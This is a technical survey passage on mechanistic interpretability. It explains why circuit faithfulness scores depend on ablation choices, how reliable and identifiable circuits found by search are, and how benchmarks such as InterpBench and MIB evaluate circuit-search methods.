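### How the same circuit can score 85% and 60%

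Suppose a model scores 4.0 on some task. A researcher replaces everything outside a circuit with average activations, and the circuit scores 3.4. The empty circuit scores 0. Faithfulness is then

$$\frac{3.4 - 0}{4.0 - 0} = 85\%.$$

Someone else tests the same circuit on the same prompts, but fills in activations from other prompts instead of averages, a method known as resample ablation. The circuit now scores 2.0. The empty circuit scores −1.0, because the borrowed activations favour a different answer. Faithfulness is

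$$\frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 60\%.$$

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference. By that rule, this circuit barely passes with averages but clearly fails with resampling.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model scores 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, while the circuit scores 2 and 6, with a baseline of zero. The circuit's mean is 4 and the model's is 5, which gives 80%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 200% and 67%, which average 133%. Averaging the percentages gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. If the model scores 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit scores 2, the percentage for that prompt is 20,000%.

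### Three published circuits, scored again

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that real circuits are just as sensitive. They list six choices that go into any such test:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads, neurons or features
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what value to put in place of the original
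- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to destroy information on a normal prompt or restore it on a contrasting one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues' main case was the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating the heads outside it. Ablating heads leaves every edge between the circuit's own heads intact, including edges the circuit doesn't contain, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit's gap was close to 150% of the model's, according to their forum summary, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. This is awkward because ablating edges is closer to a test of what the original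 paper claimed.

Other changes also affected the score. Resampling lowered it, as did ablating at every token. Sentences that begin with the repeated name scored consistently higher than those that begin with the other name. The score also rose with the number of three-name sentences in each average, and about four were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over so few sentences are noisy and push the model towards particular wrong names.

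Scores varied even more between individual sentences. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports the same problem with circuits from EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several points, where low average error can hide large variation between samples.

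The scores for the other two circuits were no more stable. One circuit completes Python documentation in a tiny attention-only model, and its edge version scored much higher with averages than with resampling. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy was zero under resampling, because the resampled activations come from an athlete in a different sport and lead the model to a wrong answer. With averages everywhere, a model can only guess and is right a third of the time. Miller and colleagues add that the team that found this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the score of zero doesn't refute their findings.

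### What the replacement value leaves in place

Much of the disagreement arises because the choice of ablation changes which task the circuit must perform. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes its whole contribution. Replacing it with an average over sentences about people removes the particular name but keeps the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest using zeros if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and averages if that decision is taken as given.

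In the comments on the forum summary, one commenter objected that a clear enough question does have a correct ablation, and Miller's team agreed. Another pointed out that replacing activations with their averages over ordinary web text should have much the same effect as replacing them with zeros. "Mean ablation" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which prompts the mean covers.

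This also explains why ACDC, the greedy search described earlier, did badly on transformers compiled from known programs unless it patched in zeros. One of the programs computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's, and one of its edges carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching in activations from another prompt leaves them intact and the edge looks unnecessary. Patching in zeros erases them, so the edge looks necessary. The original list of correct edges assumed zeros. Miller and colleagues made a list that matched resampling and adapted two rival algorithms to work on edges, and all three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

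A mixture-of-experts model would add another choice. K2's router sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, so a typical expert runs on about 2% of tokens. A researcher could average an expert's output over those tokens alone, or over all tokens, counting the rest as zeros. If the router used its experts equally, the average over all tokens would be 48 times smaller, and replacing the expert's output with it would be nearly the same as zero ablation.

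Some results do hold when the ablation method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model picks up off-by-one addition, where every sum is one too high. Ablating a set of heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every example, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values specific to each example. But this test measured accuracy after removing only a few heads, whereas isolating a circuit means replacing nearly the whole model, so the replacement values can affect far more of it.

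There is also no fixed conversion from one method to another. Resampling lowered the score of the indirect-object circuit, yet *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that in early experiments good scores were much easier to get with patched activations than with averages, though the circuits found with patching were less complete and less satisfying to read. Some newer studies use more than one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same heads by removing their output and by patching in both directions.

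### The output, the prompts and the size of the circuit

A logit gap compares only two words. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 10, "John" 6 and "the" 9, while the circuit gives them 4, 0 and 9. The gap between the names is 4 in both cases, so the circuit gets a perfect score. But if these were the only three words, the probability of "Mary" would fall from 72% in the full model to under 1% in the circuit, which would predict "the" instead.

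The KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution, would detect this. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used it to look for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its model. The indirect-object and Python-documentation circuits both failed on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. But the KL divergence has no upper limit, so there is no natural point to call 0%.

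The contrasting prompts matter as much as the normal ones, because the circuit only has to explain the difference between them. For refusal, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* runs the same harmful request twice, once normally and once with the model's "refusal direction" removed from its activations, instead of using a contrasting prompt. The circuit explains how the model rebuilds that direction, which may not be how refusal arises from the words of the request, so the paper calls it a "reconstruction circuit".

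Circuit size is easy to overlook, but a faithfulness score means little without it, because the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. Marks and colleagues could explain most of a small model's behaviour on a grammar task using fewer than 100 features. But for the circuit they labelled by hand, on one of the harder sentence types, they raised the threshold for including nodes to keep the work manageable. That left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. Some of those nodes were SAE errors, which count towards the score although nobody can interpret them.

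### Causal scrubbing

The scores so far measure which parts matter, but not whether those parts do what the researcher thinks they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both. The researcher first writes down what each component is supposed to compute. A program then replaces each activation with one from a different prompt on which that component should compute the same value. If the researcher considers an activation irrelevant, its replacement can come from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave as before.

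For instance, if a node only detects whether a number is even, its activation on 8 should work just as well when the input is 14. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the heads that point to the first "John" by changing the repeated name but keeping its position.

The full method treats every path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. If we count each head as having a single input, GPT-2 small has about $10^{17}$ such paths for one token, and K2 would have about $10^{129}$. Miller and colleagues say the method is often intractable, and they left it out of their experiments.

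This test is also hard to pass. The OpenAI team says that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, even though it trained its models to have unusually simple circuits. In early results, one of the method's two conditions was by itself much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. But a vague hypothesis passes easily. The claim that every component depends on the entire prompt explains nothing, yet it gets a perfect score because it allows no replacements.

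### Scores for attribution graphs

Ordinary faithfulness would always be 100% for an attribution graph, because the graph's error nodes make it reproduce the model's output exactly on its own prompt. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that, when traced back to its source, starts at words in the prompt and not at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes with more influence.

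Suppose "Austin" gets 80% of its input from a "Texas" feature and 20% from an error node, and "Texas" gets 75% from the word "Dallas" and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$. The completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 78\%.$$

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for each step that the features explain, even if an error node feeds into an earlier step.

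The word "completeness" now has three meanings in this literature:

| Used by | What it measures | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Difference between circuit and model after removing the same parts from both | 0 |
| Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues | Score left after ablating the circuit | 0 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Weighted share of nodes' inputs that don't come from error nodes | 1 |

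Marks and colleagues' version is much easier to pass than the original. It uses only one choice of $K$, the whole circuit, so it leaves out the mixed sets of heads on which the indirect-object circuit failed.

Neither graph score tests the real model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could score well on both even if it reached the right outputs by the wrong steps. A graph of the model's own neurons has no error nodes, so it would score 100% on both, however hard the neurons were to understand.

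Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran other checks. When the CLT replaced the MLPs, without error correction, their 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original gets right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest words. They also tested mechanistic faithfulness, their term for how closely the graph's response to a change in a feature matches the real model's. The responses generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

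### Why one percentage cannot certify an explanation

A search that tries many combinations can find a high score by luck. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that in a large graph, one can get almost any result from very few nodes by ablating many others whose effects cancel. Suppose three parts contribute +4, +6 and −6 to a score of 4. A circuit with only the +4 part scores 100%, although each omitted part has a larger effect. The commenter suggests ablating the omitted parts at random instead of all together. Removing the −6 part alone would raise the score to 10 and show that the omitted parts matter. Effects can cancel in many more ways in K2 than in GPT-2 small.

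A circuit can also score well when neurons outside it do the same job. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted 16 circuits of 20 neurons each from a model that writes children's stories. On average, they reproduced the model's probability for the right word almost exactly, with a faithfulness of 1.01. Ablating each circuit should then have removed that probability, but in five of the 16 cases more than a fifth of it remained, which suggests that other neurons support the same word.

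It helps to test a circuit both by removing parts and by restoring them. If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one on a contrasting prompt brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour depends on both parts, removing one breaks it and restoring only one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two tests to distinguish these cases from each other and from a third, in which the parts' effects add up.

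Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges is useful, but the test is easy to pass because a random set is very unlikely to contain any particular path through the model. If 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges were chosen at random, they would include a given three-edge path less than once in a million tries. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit scored better than all 100.

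A circuit could pass all of these tests and still be explained wrongly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* notes that its statistical test can show that a set of heads has an unusual effect, but not that the set is unique or that its interpretation is right. Wang and colleagues would have got the same 87% if they had swapped their descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. The evidence for those descriptions comes from separate experiments, such as checking that a name mover copies the name it attends to.

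## Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

More than one circuit can pass all of these tests. If two quite different circuits reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, researchers can't tell from a faithfulness score which one the model uses, or whether that question has a single answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to one value. It is far from clear that circuits are identifiable in this sense.

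### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can do so for a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections, and so 262,144 subsets of connections. The team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

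They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates such as AND and OR. A neuron often fits more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

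The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round", which have different intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and the network passed this test perfectly for both, with 159 different ways of assigning steps to neurons.

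When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. No network had just a single circuit with a single interpretation.

Extrapolating this growth to language models would be a mistake. Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ by only a connection or two. The count also fell when the team trained a network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four, and a language model performs many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this search was much like the earlier ones on small networks.

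When many explanations fit a network's behavior, someone who only wants to predict or control the network on familiar inputs could use any of them. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know what the model will do in a new situation, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree elsewhere. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account just because it needs one more neuron.

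### How much depends on the sample of prompts?

In a language model, researchers face a more ordinary problem first, which is that the search itself may give a different answer each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. For one prompt $x$ and one contrasting prompt $x'$, exact patching gives edge $e$ a definite score $S(e,x,x')$. A circuit for a whole task depends on the average over all such pairs,

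$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\left[S(e,x,x')\right],$$

which researchers have to estimate from the prompts they happen to have. They then keep the edges with the highest estimates.

The team computed exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and the scores varied widely from sentence to sentence. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG add their own errors to this variation. The team then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, changed how strongly they corrupted the contrasting prompt, and used medians instead of means. They did this on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and report that small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits.

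The cutoff makes this worse. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.022 and 0.020, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, a researcher would rank them in the wrong order about 44% of the time, and even with 10,000 prompts, about 8% of the time. If many edges have scores close to the cutoff, chance largely determines which of them end up in the circuit.

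Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their circuits are. This would take little compute even for Kimi K2, if someone had software that could compute its gradients. Under the earlier assumptions, EAP-IG would take about two minutes on 1,000 prompts. When the scores are simple averages, the researcher could store every edge's score on every prompt, about 46 GB at two bytes per score, and recompute the averages for each resample without running the model again.

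But some of the variation is systematic. Franco and colleagues, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits for individual indirect-object sentences fall into families that depend on the sentence template. If the model uses different routes for two kinds of sentence, a larger sample will give a more precise average of the two routes, but that average may not describe either one.

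### Different edges, same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined what repeated searches have in common, using a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The team sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, with newly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

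Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

| Pythia model | Edges in the model | Share of edges kept | Overlap between repeated searches | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
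| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

*Overlap is for searches in the same frequency band. The divergence is for the circuit used to choose each model's threshold.*

The circuits found in larger models keep a smaller share of the edges, mainly because larger models have more edges. The circuits themselves range from about 400 to 3,600 edges, and the smallest are in the smallest model. Circuits in larger models also diverge more from the full model, but some of this rise may come from the ACDC threshold, which the team chose separately for each model, and not from the model's size. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of edges, but the threshold for the 1.4B model was 2.5 times higher, so ACDC removed more edges and allowed a larger error.

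The fall in overlap is harder to dismiss. An index of 0.39 means two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Two random sets of edges that size would have an index of about 0.014, so the circuits overlap far more than they would by chance. But only 21–27% of the edges in the 1.4B model appeared in all three searches for the same band.

Yet a circuit from one search worked equally well on another search's prompts, with 99% to 102% of its original accuracy. Edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency band also helped with the others. When the team added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the edges came from.

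A network with spare routes can produce this pattern. Suppose a mechanism has ten steps, and at each step either of two edges can carry the information. ACDC keeps only one edge of each pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible circuits, all equally small and equally good. Two circuits chosen at random share five edges on average, out of about fifteen that appear in either, so their index is about 0.33. A researcher comparing their edges might well conclude that the model has two mechanisms, although the ten steps are the same in both.

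The Pythia results fit this picture fairly well. In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model larger than 70M. The heads that do the copying are the same previous-token and induction heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and almost all of them appeared in every condition.

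Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Any circuit that reproduces the model's behavior on one sample of copying prompts should reproduce it on another, so good transfer doesn't show that two circuits work in the same way. The team also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in models above 70M parameters. But that figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At the last layer, the state may already contain the answer, however the model arrived at it.

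Their control experiment is more convincing. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation showed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits ACDC found for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms this distinct, though mechanisms in an ordinary language model might be much harder to separate.

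### Consistency and specificity

Researchers can also judge circuits by comparing them across prompts and tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this for six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The team selected the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 prompts, then defined a task's circuit as the nodes selected for at least half of the prompts.

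Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The specificity gap measures how much more a task's accuracy falls when the team ablates that task's circuit than when it ablates another task's, on average. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when the team ablates the circuit for task $B$. The gap is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other five tasks.

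| Units and search method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of neurons are specific to the task but change from prompt to prompt. Using heads and MLP blocks instead gives circuits that stay much the same across prompts, but we learn little from them about the particular task.

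The high consistency in the top row is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so a 10% circuit has 23 nodes. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those. Any two sets of 23 MLP blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 20, whatever the prompt or task.

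Small units don't have this problem, and the neuron circuits stayed inconsistent when the team varied their size from 1% to 30% of all neurons. Ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged only on the indirect-object task, as one would expect if larger models also do this task mainly with attention heads.

In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The team tested features only in this model and considers the result preliminary.

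The tradeoff between stability and distinctness might persist in a larger model, or the model might have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is both stable and distinct. None of the tasks studied required the model to write a long answer or reason in several steps.

### Could chance produce the same result?

Beating random sets of edges, as every circuit in the Pythia study did, is a low bar. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a much higher one with three tests of what an ideal circuit would do:

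- *Equivalence*: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the team adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from those.

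They applied these three tests to six published circuits. The two circuits from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and the Python-documentation circuit passed only minimality. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, two of the best known, failed all three.

A circuit that fails the equivalence test may still match the model closely. One that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one with huge errors in both directions could pass. A pass may also mean only that there was too little data to detect a flaw. The minimality results are more useful because they identify edges that a researcher can drop. For two of the circuits, the team removed 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

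Random circuits still come from a trained model, so a further check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the resulting features got automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and even a random network passes some of it on, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to compute anything, though this doesn't make the features of trained models meaningless. Evidence from interventions is better, because suppressing a feature in an untrained network can't disrupt an ability the network never had.

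### An artefact, or the wrong level of detail?

Circuits may be largely artefacts of the search. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides the best evidence for this by comparing two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP. When both methods searched for heads and MLP blocks on the same task, their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

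But removing a circuit that was purely an artefact would have little effect on the model. In the Pythia study, removing a circuit's edges and keeping all the others cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than 0.5% for the other six. This also limits how different the alternatives can be, because a model with a second complete circuit that shared no edges with the first should have kept working.

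The other reading is that the circuits describe something real in too much detail. The right description would then be a series of steps, such as "find where this word occurred before, then copy what came next", and the exact edges would be incidental. The Pythia results mostly support this reading, at least for copying. When the team kept every outgoing edge of the components in the common core, instead of just the selected edges, accuracy in the 1.4B model rose by 85 percentage points. The common core evidently contained the right components, but the common edges alone were not enough.

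However, a coarser description isn't automatically better. Whole MLP blocks are so coarse that every task seems to use the same ones. In the XOR networks, even the algorithm wasn't unique, so describing the steps instead of the edges wouldn't have removed the ambiguity. There is also no standard test for whether two sets of steps are the same mechanism.

The two readings are compatible, and each seems right about part of the evidence. The list of edges from a single search partly reflects the choice of method and sample. Steps that recur across searches and methods, and that break the behaviour when removed, deserve more confidence. For models with a billion parameters or more, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least five searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. Repeated searches with ACDC take a lot of compute, since finding 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.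 Even one search on Kimi K2 would take weeks.

### What happens in larger models?

None of these studies goes beyond 4 billion parameters, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Repeated searches agreed less in the larger Pythia models, and larger XOR networks had more explanations, but networks with more tasks to perform had fewer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed a 1-billion-parameter model through its training and found that consistency was highest early on and then declined.

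None of these studies tested experts, which in models like K2 are smaller than whole MLP layers but larger than single neurons. Circuits of experts might be both consistent and specific if the router sends similar problems to the same experts, but they might be neither if routing has little to do with the task. Routing is easy to record, so a researcher with enough computer memory to run K2 could measure how consistent it is without patching.

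## Is there a standard test for interpretability methods?

Researchers have no agreed, independent way to decide which method to trust when two search methods, such as EAP-IG and RelP, return different circuits for the same task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, says that widely accepted evaluation standards are still lacking. Researchers also score different methods by different measures, such as reconstruction for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and faithfulness for circuit searches, so the improvements they report are hard to compare.

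Several groups have tried to create a standard test. Some built models whose circuits they knew in advance, others defined a shared set of tasks and scores, and others tested whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones at a practical task.

### Models with known circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Steps that work on one token at a time become MLPs, and steps that combine information from several tokens become attention heads. The compiler then arranges these parts in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on.

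One of the programs Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC computes the fraction of x's. It becomes a transformer with a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which hold the input. An MLP writes into the 13th whether the current token is an x, and an attention head averages those values across tokens and writes the fraction into the 14th.

Compiled models are poor substitutes for trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so they have no superposition.

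In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to particular heads or MLPs in a new transformer. During training, they patched the same step in both the compiled model and the new one, and penalised the new one whenever the outputs differed.

That alone doesn't prevent unassigned nodes from affecting the output. Suppose the program outputs $3x+2$, and one node is assigned to compute $3x$. Two unassigned nodes could add $x$ and subtract $x$. The output would always be right, even when the assigned node was patched, but patching either of the other two would change it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched the unassigned nodes and penalised any change in the output.

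The collection has 86 models, 85 of which follow compiled programs. The other is a transformer with six layers of four heads that follows a simplified indirect-object circuit. The team compared search methods using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On the 16 models in the main comparison, ACDC beat every other method except EAP-IG, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did badly. The benchmark itself might be the cause, because the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the models were trained until they matched their circuits perfectly.

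The known circuits also depend on the type of ablation. When the team replaced activations with averages, only nodes in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, some nodes outside it did too. They accept that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Each model is tiny and runs a single algorithm, so a method that does well on them could still fail on a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) similarly tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. They found that one type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the real features. Researchers could not have seen this directly in a language model, because its true features are unknown.

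### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), is the most serious attempt at a common test for circuits. It has four tasks: the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and fixes the contrasting prompt for every example. Researchers upload their results, and the organisers score them on private test data.

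One track is for circuits. Mueller and colleagues observed that people use "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the parts that help with a task and finding every part that affects it. They therefore defined two scores. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, using the formula from Marks and colleagues. The scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

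A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, while the best CMD (circuit-model distance) is zero. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.4, the method would score well on CPR (1.4) but poorly on CMD (0.4). The team measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimates the area from those measurements.

The table gives CMD for several methods and their AUROC on an extra model that the team trained to follow a known indirect-object circuit.

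| Method | AUROC, known circuit | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
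| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

*AUROC is better when higher, and the other columns, which give CMD, are better when lower.*

EAP-IG did best on average, with several others close behind. Methods that choose whole nodes did badly, partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes their circuits look large. Surprisingly, exact patching did far worse on Qwen than EAP, which only approximates it, and did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it was so slow, and that testing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together.

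The results in the known-circuit column also differ from those of InterpBench, where Gupta and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed far better than plain EAP. In this column, the two methods score nearly the same. The ranking of methods therefore depends on which model they are tested on, even when the correct circuit is known.

### Small circuits barely count

CMD weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges. Circuits that achieve nothing until they contain every edge would score about 0.75, roughly the same as random edges.

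A method whose circuits were useless with up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, slightly better than the best score on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. But researchers mostly want to read circuits with under 1% of the edges. ACDC's greater-than circuit had 0.2% of the edges, and 1% of the edges in a model like Kimi K2 would be about 230,000. A method could therefore get the best score without finding a circuit small enough for a person to read. Measuring size on a logarithmic scale would give small circuits more weight.

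The faithfulness score may have a deeper flaw. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026) edited known circuits to make pairs of the same size, and found that the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well could get the higher score. Their explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the input to the remaining parts, so the test doesn't show how those parts behave in the intact model. A better search algorithm wouldn't help if the wrong circuit then scored highest.

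### Testing a proposed algorithm

MIB's other track tests whether a particular part of a model's activations represents a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, replacing the stored value with the value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

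For the position of the right answer in Llama's multiple-choice questions, a method that learns directions from labelled examples averaged 77% over layers. Choosing plain dimensions of the activation vector averaged 66%, and choosing SAE features 58%. Across the benchmark, SAE features were no better than plain dimensions. Mueller and colleagues call these dimensions "neurons", but they are not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

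No method did well at finding the carry. The models may not carry at all, in which case even a perfect method would fail. This track can only test for algorithms that someone has already thought of.

### What happened when others took part

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB. Three teams entered a total of eight methods for locating circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating causal variables.

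One team averaged the edge scores from several methods and got the highest CPR on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR that high means the circuits typically scored far above the full model. That is good if the aim is to find helpful parts, but it makes the circuits a poor description of the model.

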